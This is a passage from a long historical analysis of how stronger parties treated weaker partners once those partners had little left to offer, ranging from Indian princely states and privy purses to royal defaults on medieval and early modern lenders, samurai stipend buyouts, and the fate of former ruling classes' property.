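| 1857–1947 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

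Before Dalhousie, the British took most of their territory in wars, but under him 32 of 34 districts came from states that were not fighting them.

Iyer's figures also show that the policy of a new governor-general, Dalhousie, made childless rulers' states much less safe after 1848. Between 1835 and 1847, fifteen rulers died without a natural heir, and the British annexed one of their states. Under Dalhousie, rulers of eight states died without a natural heir, and the British permanently annexed four. Dalhousie annexed only three of the 65 other states in Iyer's data. All these princes were already too weak to resist before the policy changed, so weakness cannot explain the increased risk to childless rulers' states.

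The four states that escaped lasting annexation show what could still restrain Dalhousie. Orchha had an earlier agreement that allowed its ruler to adopt an heir. The directors in London overruled Dalhousie on Karauli, and his successor, Lord Canning, gave Ajaigarh back. In Chhatarpur, the British let a nephew succeed.

### Why annexation stopped

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. It was especially strong in Awadh, and the widowed queen of Jhansi became one of its best-known leaders. Most of the large princes helped the British or stayed out. Canning said their states had acted as breakwaters against a storm that would otherwise have swept the British away.

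After the Crown took over from the Company, Queen Victoria proclaimed on 1 November 1858 that Britain wanted no more territory in India and that the Company's treaties with the princes would be "scrupulously maintained". Canning later sent rulers written guarantees that Britain would recognise adopted heirs. The government publicised the proclamation well beyond India. The British Library's *Vol 261 Squadron and Miscellaneous*, a file of letters from Britain's representative in the Persian Gulf, includes Persian and Arabic translations of it that he distributed to local rulers. These rulers also had treaties with Britain, so they had reason to notice if it broke its word to the princes.

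Britain largely kept the promise not to annex. The one district it added after 1857 came from the ruler of Gwalior in exchange for other land. In 1881 it even returned Mysore to its royal family after governing it directly for fifty years.

Gratitude can explain favours to loyal princes, such as the return of the Nizam's districts, but not why rulers who had done little in 1857 received the same guarantee about adoption. Fear of another revolt explains both the breadth of the guarantee and its timing, since Dalhousie's annexations had just alarmed princes everywhere.

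Indirect rule also saved Britain officials and soldiers, but this cannot explain the reversal because it had done so before 1857 too. Iyer finds that the princes raised more tax per head than the British did in their own districts, but paid Britain between nothing and 28 per cent of their revenue in tribute. Britain therefore gave up a good deal of income by leaving them alone. This loss mattered less because Britain had already taken much of the best farmland. The districts it annexed get an average of 1,503 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,079 in the former princely states.

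If Britain spared the princes mainly out of fear, they had regained some bargaining power, because they could withhold their help in the next revolt. They later supplied troops and money in both world wars and served as conservative allies against Indian nationalists. So their survival from 1858 to 1947 is weaker evidence than it seems that a stronger party will spare partners who have nothing left to offer.

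### Paramountcy

Although Britain stopped annexing states, it increasingly claimed powers over them that no treaty had granted. Officials called this supremacy *paramountcy*. In 1860 Canning claimed a right to correct abuses that might cause disorder, and *The Native States of India* describes how the government intervened inside allied states to remedy abuses. Iyer examined 71 states for the period from 1858 to 1947, and 21 of them had a ruler deposed. The British usually replaced a deposed ruler with a relative, so a dynasty could keep its state even though the prince who had relied on the treaty lost his throne.

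Britain had taken the province of Berar as security for soldiers' pay, and in 1902 it persuaded the Nizam to lease the province permanently for 2.5 million rupees a year. His successor asked for Berar back in the 1920s and proposed that a commission examine the claim. In March 1926 the viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that no Indian ruler could negotiate with Britain as an equal. He wrote that British supremacy was "not based only upon treaties and engagements, but exists independently of them".

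The letter alarmed other princes, who wanted Britain to define its powers. They hired a leading English barrister to argue before a committee under Sir Harcourt Butler that Britain had only the powers their predecessors had agreed to give it. The Butler Committee rejected this argument in 1929 and refused to define paramountcy, concluding that "paramountcy must remain paramount" and must adapt to changing needs. But it recommended that Britain should not transfer its relationship with the princes to an elected Indian government without their consent.

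The princes negotiated constantly and often obstructed British plans, so The India Forum (2021) warns against treating them as puppets. In 1935 Parliament passed a plan for an Indian federation that could begin only if enough princes joined. Britain especially wanted the Nizam to join, because he ruled the most populous state. In 1936 it formally recognised his sovereignty over Berar and let his heir use the title Prince of Berar, although it continued to run the province. The Nizam had made almost the same legal arguments ten years earlier, when Britain did not need his signature. The federation never began because too few princes joined.

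### The end of the treaties

Under the Indian Independence Act of 1947, Britain's treaties with the princes lapsed. This followed the Butler Committee's advice in a narrow sense, because Britain ended paramountcy instead of transferring it. But it also ended the protection for which the princes had made concessions. Hyderabad had given up land in 1800 in return for permanent defence. When Britain ended that defence, the land became part of independent India instead of being returned to Hyderabad.

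Every state was now independent in theory, but the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, urged the rulers to join India or Pakistan, and Indian leaders made it clear that holding out would be dangerous. Nearly all of the states surrounded by Indian territory joined India by 15 August. They gave up only defence, foreign affairs and communications, most of which Britain had already controlled. The agreement they signed also left them free to reject any future constitution. About ten states joined Pakistan over the following months, including Kalat, which acceded in March 1948 after heavy pressure. Kashmir's accession to India in October 1947 led to war between the two countries.

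Rulers who had kept their internal powers in August 1947 had signed nearly all of them away by 1950. Many were forced to renegotiate, although some of the pressure came from their own subjects, who wanted elected governments. The Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993) describes how the government turned 554 states into fourteen administrative units. It merged 216 into neighbouring provinces and grouped another 310 into six unions.

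The Nizam of Hyderabad refused to join India. In November 1947 he and India agreed to keep existing arrangements in place for a year, but each soon accused the other of violating the agreement. A militia that supported his rule attacked opponents, and India restricted trade with the state. He appealed to the United Nations in August 1948. Indian troops invaded on 13 September, before the agreement expired, and his army surrendered within five days. An inquiry for the Indian government later estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died during and after the invasion, most of them Muslims killed by soldiers or Hindu mobs after the surrender. Britain, which had long called the Nizam its "Faithful Ally", did not intervene.

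### The privy purses

In exchange for their states, the princes received annual payments called privy purses. Under Gwalior's 1948 agreement, the amounts could "neither be increased nor reduced for any reason whatsoever", though the payments to the next rulers of Gwalior and Indore were to be settled later. The purses totaled about 58 million rupees a year. V. P. Menon, who negotiated many of the mergers, thought this a small price, since the states' cash balances alone came to 770 million rupees.

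In 1949 Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible, told the assembly drafting India's constitution that the rulers had already done their part. If India failed to pay, he said, it would commit "a breach of faith". The assembly wrote the rulers' privy purses into the constitution, made them free of income tax and charged them to central revenue, so that Parliament did not have to vote on them each year. But another article barred courts from hearing disputes over the princes' agreements.

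From then on the princes had nothing more to hand over, yet India paid them for another two decades. The payments came under serious threat only after some princes joined opposition parties and helped defeat the ruling Congress party in several places in the 1967 elections. That year Congress called for an end to the payments. In September 1970 the lower house of Parliament passed a constitutional amendment to abolish them, but the upper house voted 149 to 75, a fraction of a vote short of the required two-thirds. Within hours the president signed orders withdrawing recognition from every prince, which stopped the payments without an amendment.

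The princes sued, and on 15 December the Supreme Court ruled for them by nine votes to two. The government argued that it had inherited British paramountcy and could therefore take back a prince's status. Writing for seven of the judges in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, Shah (1970) answered that paramountcy had ended with British rule and that the president had only the powers the constitution gave him. The majority also held that the constitution itself created the duty to pay, so the bar on disputes over the old agreements did not apply. Justice Mitter, one of the dissenters, also considered the president's order unjustified, but he thought the bar prevented the Court from issuing a binding judgment to that effect.

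The ruling protected the purses only as long as the constitution stayed the same. The Rajya Sabha's *Supreme Court's Judgment on Presidential Order re derecognition of Princes* (1970), a record of the upper house's debate that day, shows members already asking whether the government would bring a new bill or call an election. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election, and her party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. In December 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to end the purses without compensating the princes. The Gazette of India's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) declares that all rights and obligations concerning the purses "are extinguished".

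In the official reasons attached to *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, the government called the purses and privileges "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". That was true, but Patel had presented the purses as payment for something the princes had already delivered, so on his account they were owed whether or not the princes still served a function.

The Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment in 1993. Patel had said that nothing compelled the rulers to merge their states, but the Court said their subjects had forced them to join India, which could have absorbed the states even without the rulers' consent. It concluded that the purses were political pensions and that stopping them broke no solemn pledge. Patel's account omits Hyderabad, and the Court's omits how much easier the princes' signatures had made the merger.

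### What the families kept

The princes lost their sovereignty in two stages, giving up foreign policy under the British and internal government between 1947 and 1950. In those same years India took over their state revenues and partly replaced them with pensions, which it ended in 1971. Assadi's date of 1948 for the loss of their lands is therefore roughly right for the states they governed, but not for the land they owned privately.

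Under the Gwalior agreement, rulers kept full ownership of their private property. Each had to submit a list of land, securities and cash. If anyone disputed whether an item belonged to the ruler or the state, a person chosen by the Indian government, the stronger party, made the final decision. Families still kept palaces, jewels and large estates, and the 1971 amendment did not affect these holdings. Land reform and wealth taxes later reduced many of the fortunes, as they did those of other rich Indians, and some families turned their palaces into hotels.

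During India's invasion of Hyderabad in 1948, the state's finance minister moved about £1 million to a London bank account in the name of Pakistan's high commissioner. Pakistan claimed the money, which stayed frozen for seven decades. In 2019 the High Court in London ruled in favour of the Nizam's heirs and India, who had agreed to settle their competing claims. By then the account held about £35 million.

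## Case histories of lenders to medieval and early modern rulers

India's princes had nothing more to hand over once they had merged their states, and a lender was in much the same position once a king had spent the loan. Few lenders could sue a king or seize his property. Most could only refuse to lend again, and a banker who ran out of money lost that leverage too. Royal accounts sometimes show when a banker ran out of money, which helps to date the end of his bargaining power.

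### Why a king would repay

In 1981, the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz gave a well-known explanation of why a king would repay his loans. A king's income varies, and he most needs money when revenue falls or a war begins. If a default would permanently end his access to loans, he has the same kind of reason to repay as the king in the harbour example had to keep paying rent.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that reputation alone cannot support such lending. Their argument depends on the king being able to save. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and he borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in each good one. One good year he refuses to pay, spends 2 of the 22 and deposits the other 20 with a foreign banker. The next year he withdraws the 20, which is as much as he would have borrowed. In every later good year he deposits 20 again instead of paying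 a lender 22, so he is 2 better off each time, even if his savings earn no interest, and he never needs another loan. Lenders who foresee this will not lend unless they can punish him in some other way, such as by disrupting his trade.

One reply is that the foreign banker may cheat too. Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* describes a Genoese banker who failed to return 300,000 ducats he held for Philip II of Spain. A king who cannot save safely still needs loans. He may also find it hard to replace the lenders he has cheated, because new lenders can see that he would have reason to default again.

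Lenders may also forgive some defaults. Grossman and Van Huyck, in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, distinguish an excusable default, which happens in circumstances both sides had tacitly allowed for, from an unjustified repudiation. In their model, rulers sometimes default excusably but never repudiate, because repudiating would end their access to loans. None of these arguments gives a king a reason to repay a banker who can no longer lend, unless other lenders would punish him for defaulting.

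### England's Jews

Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, used similar reasoning to explain when medieval kings confiscated property. A group that can punish a king only by refusing to deal with him is in danger once others can replace it. Veitch thought the arrival of Italian bankers had allowed Edward I to expropriate and expel England's Jews.

Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, objected that no one would keep lending to a king who was bound to repudiate eventually. In his account, the king protected Jewish lenders because he could tax their loans to other people. Suppose the lenders have 100 on loan and pay him 12 a year in tax. If he could earn only 10 a year by seizing the 100 and using it himself, he leaves them alone. If Italian lenders take some of their customers and the tax falls to 6, he gains by seizing the loans. A war could have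 the same effect by making immediate cash worth more to him.

The Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and by 1200 Jews made most of the loans in England. Perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews lived there, in a population of about four million. In 1190 a mob in York massacred the city's Jewish community, apparently to destroy records of debts. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) describes how the crown responded by requiring lenders to register every loan and keep a copy in an official chest. Royal officers helped the lenders collect what borrowers owed. This system protected the lenders, but the king could also see from the records how much they could pay him. Lawyers held that everything a Jew owned belonged to the king, so the lenders had very few rights against him.

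In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time from the Jewish community and allowed several years to pay. He then fought expensive wars for which Parliament would not grant taxes, and demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244. Lenders had to call in loans early or sell them cheaply to courtiers, who seized the borrowers' land. By the 1250s the king had ruined many of the people he depended on for money. He also stopped them from leaving, and in 1254 he refused permission to Elias, a prominent London Jew.

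The Jews therefore lost their usefulness largely because the stronger party had taken too much from them, as Olson would expect of a ruler who could not wait. Veitch cites a rough estimate that all Jewish wealth in England came to no more than £6,000 in 1274, when Italian merchants typically bought more than £23,000 of wool a year. That estimate is probably too low, because the debts Edward I seized in 1290 came to about £20,000. Jewish wealth had still declined, since a single lender, Aaron of Lincoln, left about £100,000 in 1186.

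The landowners in Parliament wanted Jewish lending to end. In 1275 Edward banned it in exchange for a tax on wool exports, but he enforced the ban poorly and later considered legalizing the lending again. In 1290 he needed money, and Parliament no longer trusted him. Koyama argues that Edward could convince Parliament he would not revive the old system only by expelling the Jews. Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received.

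Koyama rejects Veitch's and Barzel's view that the expulsion was a way to cancel debts. Edward did not owe the Jews money, he gave many of their houses to supporters, and he never collected most of the debts he seized. Veitch's point about replacement still helps explain the expulsion if taxes count as a replacement, as well as other lenders. The Jews had also lost any ally who could make trouble for Edward over the expulsion. Parliament restrained the king in its own dealings with him, but it used that power to demand that he expel people it did not represent. England did not openly readmit Jews until the 1650s.

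### The Riccardi of Lucca

The Riccardi, an Italian banking company, gave Edward I something like a modern current account with a large overdraft, according to VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I*. From 1275 they collected the new wool duty, worth about £10,000 a year, along with other royal revenue, and they paid his bills. He usually owed them between £10,000 and £20,000, probably at about 15 per cent interest.

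In 1290 the pope gave Edward the proceeds of a tax on the English clergy. Other Italian companies were to transfer £66,667 of this money to the Riccardi on his behalf, but most of the transfer was probably only on paper. War with France broke out in 1294, and Edward asked for the cash. The Riccardi could not raise it, because the French king and the pope had been taking money out of the Italian companies, leaving none of them with much to lend. Edward took the wool duty away from the Riccardi and seized their wool and the debts owed to them. He recovered about £50,000. *Italian Firms in Late Medieval England and their Bankruptcy* (Del Punta 2019) dates the company's failure to 1300.

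Edward had kept the arrangement for about twenty years and ended it as soon as the Riccardi could not supply what he needed. It is less clear that he broke a promise to them, because they were holding his money and could not return it, so he could present the seizure as collecting a debt. They asked for a new settlement of accounts, believing that his overdraft and the goods he had seized would cancel most of what they owed, but they could not persuade him to rescue them.

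The seizure proved expensive for Edward. He turned to smaller lenders, some of whom charged 40 or even 150 per cent a year, and his heavy taxes and compulsory purchases helped cause a constitutional crisis in 1297. The high rates may reflect the lenders' fear that he would seize their property too, but they also had less money than the Riccardi, and he was now fighting several wars. By 1299 he had a new main banker, the Frescobaldi of Florence. When news of the deal caused a run on their bank, he promised them £10,000 in compensation, which shows that he saw the value of protecting a lender who still had money.

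### Two French confiscations

The Knights Templar, a religious order founded to fight in the Crusades, also ran a bank. Inner Temple's *The Knights Templars* describes how they held deposits, moved money between branches as far apart as London and Constantinople, and paid pensions that kings had promised to wartime allies. They lost most of their military purpose after 1291, when the crusaders lost Acre, their last major stronghold in the Holy Land. By the early fourteenth century, Italian bankers had also become important in French royal finance.

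Philip IV expelled France's Jews and seized their property in 1306. On 13 October 1307 his officers arrested Templars throughout France on charges of heresy, and interrogators used torture to obtain confessions. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and gave its property to another order, the Hospitallers, who had to pay Philip 200,000 livres to settle a debt he said the Templars owed him. Romsics (2019) studies both episodes in Toulouse through the sales of Jewish houses and a 1313 inventory of Templar possessions. Philip's attacks on two groups of lenders within fifteen months suggest that he needed money, but he may also have believed the charges or wanted to show his power over the pope. The pope, who should have been the Templars' strongest ally, depended too much on Philip to save them.

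Jacques Cœur, a merchant from Bourges, supplied the court of Charles VII and lent him money to recapture Normandy from the English in 1449 and 1450. In July 1451 the king had him arrested on suspicion of poisoning a royal mistress. That accusation failed, but in 1453 royal commissioners convicted him of other offences, including extortion and selling weapons to Muslims. Charles confiscated his property and imposed a huge fine. Cœur escaped, and in 1456 he died while serving with a papal fleet. His sons later recovered part of the estate.

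Charles needed Cœur's money less once he had retaken Normandy, which would explain the timing. But many courtiers owed Cœur money, and some of his enemies bought or received his estates. Both groups had reasons to press for his conviction even if the king would have gained more by keeping him.

### The Bardi and the Peruzzi

Edward III financed the start of the Hundred Years' War partly with loans from two Florentine companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi. Russell's *The societies of the Bardi and the Peruzzi* (1918) estimates that they provided him with at least £359,600. Both companies collapsed in the 1340s. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani, who had once invested in the Peruzzi, wrote that Edward then owed the Bardi 900,000 gold florins and the Peruzzi 600,000.

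Edward treated the companies badly. Russell thinks they received very little from 1340 onwards compared with what he owed. They asked for an audit, which ended with several partners in prison over money the crown claimed from them, although Edward admitted that he owed the companies more than they owed him. In 1345 the crown's accounts showed a debt of £50,493 to the Bardi for a period of about twenty months. Russell found only one payment towards it, £150 in 1347. In 1391 Richard II's council released the Bardi from whatever the crown still claimed from them, partly for the good of Edward's soul.

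Historians disagree about whether these losses destroyed the companies. Hunt, in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi*, argues that neither had enough money to lend on the scale Villani described. Hunt calculates that the Peruzzi's profits averaged about 13,000 florins a year between 1300 and 1324. The 600,000 florins Villani reported would equal 46 years of such profits. Hunt also suggests ways the companies could have recovered some of their loans without the payments appearing in government ledgers.

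Russell, who relied more on Villani, also found other causes. Depositors in Naples withdrew their money in 1341, and the king of Naples died two years later owing each company 100,000 florins. France had forced the companies to make loans in return for releasing their agents. A mob in Florence burned the Bardi family's palaces in 1343. Edward's failure to pay probably contributed to the collapse, but it could explain all of it only if he had borrowed sums that the companies may never have been able to lend.

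In 1340 the Bardi and Peruzzi companies of Florence agreed to provide 2,000 marks a month for Edward III's household, so they were still useful to him when he began to fall far behind on his debts to them. Their weakness therefore cannot explain why he first failed to pay, though his failure helped to weaken them. After they collapsed, he had even less reason to pay the debt he acknowledged. English merchants were by then lending to him and handling his wool, and an appeal from Florence's magistrates had no apparent effect.

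### Philip II and the Genoese

Philip II of Spain (r. 1556–1598) stopped paying his lenders four times, but they kept lending to him. Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of his short-term loan contracts to find out why. Genoese families provided about two-thirds of the money. They often lent together and held one another's securities, so a banker who acted against the others could lose collateral or payments that they controlled.

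The best evidence comes from September 1575, when Philip II of Spain suspended payments on 12.3 million ducats of debt, almost twice his annual revenue. Genoese bankers holding about 70 per cent of the debt negotiated as a group. Philip tried to divide his creditors by offering individual bankers exemptions in return for new loans, but nobody accepted. He exempted the Fugger family of Germany from the default, and they helped move his money abroad but did not lend to him either.

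Drelichman and Voth found that the Genoese stopped transferring money to Philip's army in Flanders, but that other bankers continued. Including coins that the crown shipped itself, Flanders received an average of 1.25 million ducats a year during the suspension, compared with 1.1 million in the four years before it. These findings count against some historians' view that the bankers won by refusing to transfer money to the army, which mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp. Philip had also sent more than enough to pay the mutineers, but he lacked officials in Flanders who would carry out his orders after the governor died.

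The refusal to lend therefore seems to have mattered more than the refusal to transfer money. In 1577 the bankers accepted losses of 30 to 58 per cent, and Philip agreed to repay an average of 62 per cent in long-term bonds backed by new taxes. The bankers also lent him another 4.2 million ducats. After his last default, in 1596, the two sides settled within about a year, and the bankers lost an average of 20 per cent.

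Drelichman and Voth conclude that lending to Philip was profitable overall. The interest rate stated in the contracts averaged 9.9 per cent. A banker who lent 100 ducats in 1566, collected 9.9 every year through 1575, and received 62 in the 1577 settlement would have earned about 6 per cent a year. A banker who made the same loan in 1574 would have got back only about 72 ducats. These hypothetical examples show why a long relationship could survive a default that badly hurt recent lenders.

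Philip and his lenders had also planned for bad years. Drelichman and Voth, in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, found hundreds of contracts whose value and due date depended on events such as the arrival of silver fleets from America. Philip defaulted when his revenue was unusually low, so lenders could treat the default as excusable. His revenue rose sharply in 1576 and 1577, which makes it hard to tell how far he settled because of the refusal to lend and how far because he could now afford to.

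The Genoese kept their bargaining power throughout Philip's reign, so their experience does not show what he would have done if they had lost it. A closer test came in the 1620s, when the Count-Duke of Olivares, chief minister to Philip's grandson, recruited Portuguese bankers as an alternative to the Genoese. The crown suspended payments again in 1627, and the Genoese lost much of their former importance.

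### The Stop of the Exchequer

Charles II of England borrowed from London goldsmiths, who acted as bankers and lent him their depositors' money. His treasury, the Exchequer, gave them written orders for repayment from future taxes. In January 1672 he suspended most of these payments so he could spend the revenue on a war against the Dutch. He owed the bankers about £1.3 million. He had promised to resume payment after a year, but he extended the suspension.

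In 1677 Charles II offered the bankers and their creditors annual interest of 6 per cent, paid from a tax on drink. The payments stopped in 1683. After the revolution of 1688 replaced Charles's brother James II with William III and Mary II, the creditors sued. They won in the Court of Exchequer, lost on appeal in 1696 and won in the House of Lords in 1700. Parliament then granted them 3 per cent a year, beginning only at the end of 1705, and allowed the government to cancel the debt by paying half the principal.

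This was poor compensation for people who had waited more than thirty years, and several of the bankers had gone bankrupt in the meantime, but it was much more than the Bardi received. The goldsmiths' creditors included many English property owners, who could use the courts and had friends in Parliament, as the East India Company's shareholders later did. The Florentines could only ask their city to write to the king.

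### Did Parliament make royal promises believable?

Dorn observes in *From credit to debt* that medieval rulers used debt mainly to cover short gaps between income and spending. After 1688 the English government borrowed far more, and for much longer. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. In 1989 the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast attributed this change to the new limits on royal power. Parliament controlled taxes and could monitor spending, and judges became harder for the king to dismiss. Since many lenders had influence in Parliament, they could trust it not to let the king cheat them. The government paid as much as 14 per cent for long-term loans in the early 1690s but could borrow at about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

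Other economic historians disagree. Gregory Clark found no sign that the revolution of 1688 changed the returns investors demanded on land and other private assets, which suggests they already considered their property fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and rose during wars. Stephan Epstein gave more weight to England's adoption of financial methods already used in other countries. The revolution probably did not reassure lenders immediately, but Parliament may have earned their trust gradually by continuing to pay.

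The bankers' suit is also evidence against a sudden change. William's government fought the bankers' claim for most of the 1690s, and Parliament then cut the debt, even while both were trying to persuade new lenders to finance wars with France. Lenders could reasonably trust Parliament to honour debts it had approved without expecting it to honour those inherited from Charles II.

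## Statistics and case histories on the property of former ruling classes

A new regime inherits its predecessor's debts, as William III's did, but it also has to decide how to treat the former rulers, who may still own much of the country but no longer control its army, courts or taxes. Some regimes have bought out the old rulers, some have left them subject to ordinary taxes and markets, and some have taken everything they owned. Few former ruling classes had signed an agreement with their successors, so their history is better evidence about how much property survives a loss of power than about broken promises.

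### Buying out Japan's samurai

In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, overthrew the shogun and formed a government in the emperor's name. Samurai made up 5 or 6 per cent of some 30 million people, according to Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. Most lived on hereditary stipends from the lords of more than 250 domains. The lords returned their domains to the emperor in 1869, and in 1871 the central government abolished the domains and took over collecting their taxes and paying the stipends.

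The government at first needed samurai because they were its trained soldiers. It began to replace them in January 1873, when it introduced conscription. That December it offered six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, to samurai with small stipends who gave up the stipend for good. About 95,000 people accepted this offer or a later one for those with larger stipends. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory, and 313,517 people received bonds with a face value of 174.6 million yen. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* gives the terms.

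| Yearly stipend | People | Average bond, yen | Interest rate | Average interest a year, yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 | 5% | 3,026 |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 | 6% | 98 |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 | 7% | 29 |
| Stipends that owners could sell | 35,304 | 265 | 10% | 27 |

A poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year, so most samurai could not live on the interest from their bonds. But the exchange itself cost the poorest very little. A samurai with a stipend of 20 yen could receive a bond worth 280 yen, fourteen times his stipend, which paid 19.60 yen a year. The larger losses came before and after the exchange. Nakamura calculates that stipends fell from 34.6 million yen a year around 1869 to 22.7 million in 1871. By 1879 the interest on everything the government had given in exchange for them was 14.5 million yen, 42 per cent of the 1869 figure,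 and rising prices reduced its real value further.

The lords did much better than their warriors. When they returned their domains, the government let each keep a tenth of the domain's revenue as personal income, often more than he had previously spent on his household. Many domains cut the stipends of high-ranking samurai by 90 per cent. The lords had given up territory that the government might otherwise have had to conquer, and Nakamura regards their favourable treatment as payment for it. The shogun's own retainers had fought on the losing side or had nothing left to surrender, and they lost about 82 per cent of their income in less than two years. Even the few who had joined the government's side early to save their estates lost an average of 85 per cent.

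The government treated the domains' creditors similarly. Foreign lenders negotiated repayment in cash and received 3.45 million of the 4 million yen they were owed. Fearing armed revolts, officials quietly let domains repay farmers who had paid taxes in advance. The merchants of Osaka had no foreign power to call on and could not threaten a revolt. Domestic lenders like them lost about 80 per cent on average, and many of the big Osaka merchant houses went bankrupt.

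Samurai rebelled in several places between 1874 and 1877. The largest revolt, led by the former government minister Saigō Takamori, began in 1877 in Kagoshima, in the far south-west, and the army took eight months to defeat it. The loss of stipends cannot fully explain this revolt. People in Kagoshima held 92 per cent of the stipends that qualified for 10 per cent bonds. These bonds were worth ten years' stipend, so the yearly interest equalled the old income. Saigō had also enthusiastically supported a drastic plan to abolish stipends in 1872. The rebels had other grievances, including conscription and a ban on wearing swords.

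Some samurai wanted the buyout. Abei Iwane, from a defeated northern domain, wrote angry letters in 1874 to a governor who was obstructing his attempt to give up his stipend. He thought unearned income was unfair to everyone else and bad for the samurai. Japan has had no civil war since the revolt of 1877, and 淵ノ上's *日本の内戦後平和構築における経済的側面*, a study of how the country made peace, examines the dismantling of samurai privilege as part of the reason. The samurai were still not secure, because inflation after the revolt reduced the value of their bonds, and most sold them. By 1882–83 they held only about 18 per cent of the bonds in the areas for which Nakamura has figures.

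### The slow decline of Britain's landed families

British landowners lost political control gradually. Most male farm workers gained the vote in 1884, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its permanent veto over laws. Cheap imported grain pushed down the price of farmland from the 1870s. Parliament also taxed large estates when their owners died, at a top rate of 8 per cent from 1894, 40 per cent from 1919 and 80 per cent by 1950.

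*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which value what people leave at death, to measure the wealth of every hereditary peer with an available record. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to the wealth of others. Serious decline began only with the Second World War, whereas historians used to date it from the fall in land prices. Between the wars, new titles for businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, kept the average up and hid a decline.

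In The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the same researchers estimate that the average peer's wealth, in today's money, was more than £20 million in the early twentieth century and about £5 million after the Second World War. The average recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures exclude wealth held in trusts, so they understate what the families controlled.

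Families had ways to avoid the 80 per cent tax at every death, which should otherwise have ruined most of them within two generations. An owner who gave away an estate long enough before dying owed nothing on it, and trusts could also protect wealth from the tax. Families had diversified too, which would explain why peers' wealth did not follow land prices. Other rich people, some of them still quite influential, could use the same methods, so Parliament could not easily close them to aristocrats alone. Other rich families also lost much of their wealth in the same period, and the average peer stayed within the richest 1 per cent. The aristocracy's decline was for the most part lawful, and the law did not single anyone out for their ancestry, though a family that sold its house to pay death duties may have called this expropriation.

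### Confiscation in Russia and China

Russia's nobles went through both a buyout and a confiscation. When the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, the state gave landowners bonds for the land that passed to the peasants, and the peasants repaid the state in instalments until 1907. Nobles still officered the army and staffed the government, so the tsar could hardly have taken their land without paying for it. Many nobles were in debt, and by 1914 the nobility had sold roughly half of the land it had kept.

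After the tsar fell in early 1917, peasants began to seize estates. The new government could not stop them, partly because its soldiers were mostly peasants. The Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd in November, and the next day a congress of workers' and soldiers' councils abolished private ownership of landed estates without compensation. The decree partly recognised what peasants had already done, and it won the Bolsheviks support they badly needed, while the nobles had nothing comparable to offer. Within months the Bolsheviks had also nationalised the banks, abolished noble rank and cancelled the old state's bonds. A noble family that had moved its money out of land, as many British families did, would therefore have lost it too.

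Many nobles emigrated or died in the civil war. A few of those who remained farmed corners of their old estates until the government evicted them under a 1925 decree. In 1935 the police deported about 11,000 people from Leningrad as "former people", the officials' term for the old upper classes and their families. Russia did not return the estates after the Soviet Union collapsed.

In China, Communist land reform in the late 1940s and early 1950s transferred more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland from landlords and richer peasants to poorer peasants. Estimates of how many landlords died in the violence range from several hundred thousand to millions. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the government closed schools and universities and persecuted people from landlord families.

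*Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors, follows these families using land reform records, censuses and household surveys. It finds that the revolutions made people more equal for a time, but that the old pattern came back. Almost half a century later, people whose grandparents had belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite earned 16 per cent more than others and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. The families had not recovered their land, but the paper finds evidence that they had passed on skills and values and that networks of relatives had survived. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) reports that elite families also persisted after the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Those more exposed to the destruction passed on a stronger commitment to the examinations for government posts, while the worst-hit regions suffered lasting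 damage.

A government can confiscate land much more easily than education. But education restored these families' position only because later employers and governments were willing to pay for it, and their 16 per cent income advantage is far smaller than the old gap between landlords and tenants.

### Constitutions written by departing elites

A ruling class that expects to lose power can first try to write protections for itself into law. Albertus and Menaldo found that 71 per cent of new democracies since 1800 began with a constitution designed under dictatorship. Such constitutions may give conservative parties extra seats, set high thresholds for changing the law, or protect former officials from prosecution.

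In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo compared these countries with democracies that had written their own constitutions. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and natural resources. Under inherited constitutions, total government spending was lower by 1.78 per cent of national income, and social spending by 0.51 per cent. Taxes on income, profits and capital gains were lower by 0.58 per cent. The gap in total spending is nearly half the typical variation within one country over time.

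How long the protection lasted varied. Between 1800 and 2006, Albertus and Menaldo count 80 periods of democracy under a constitution inherited from a dictatorship. Democrats amended the constitution in 50 of them, and in 8 dictatorship returned first. The other 22 constitutions were still unamended in 2006. Amendment became about two and a half times as likely once the former dictator had died, and even more likely if the economy slowed sharply after his death. Many of the amendments were minor, so a constitution could continue to favour the old elite after its first change. But countries that had amended their constitutions distributed resources more equally than those that had not.

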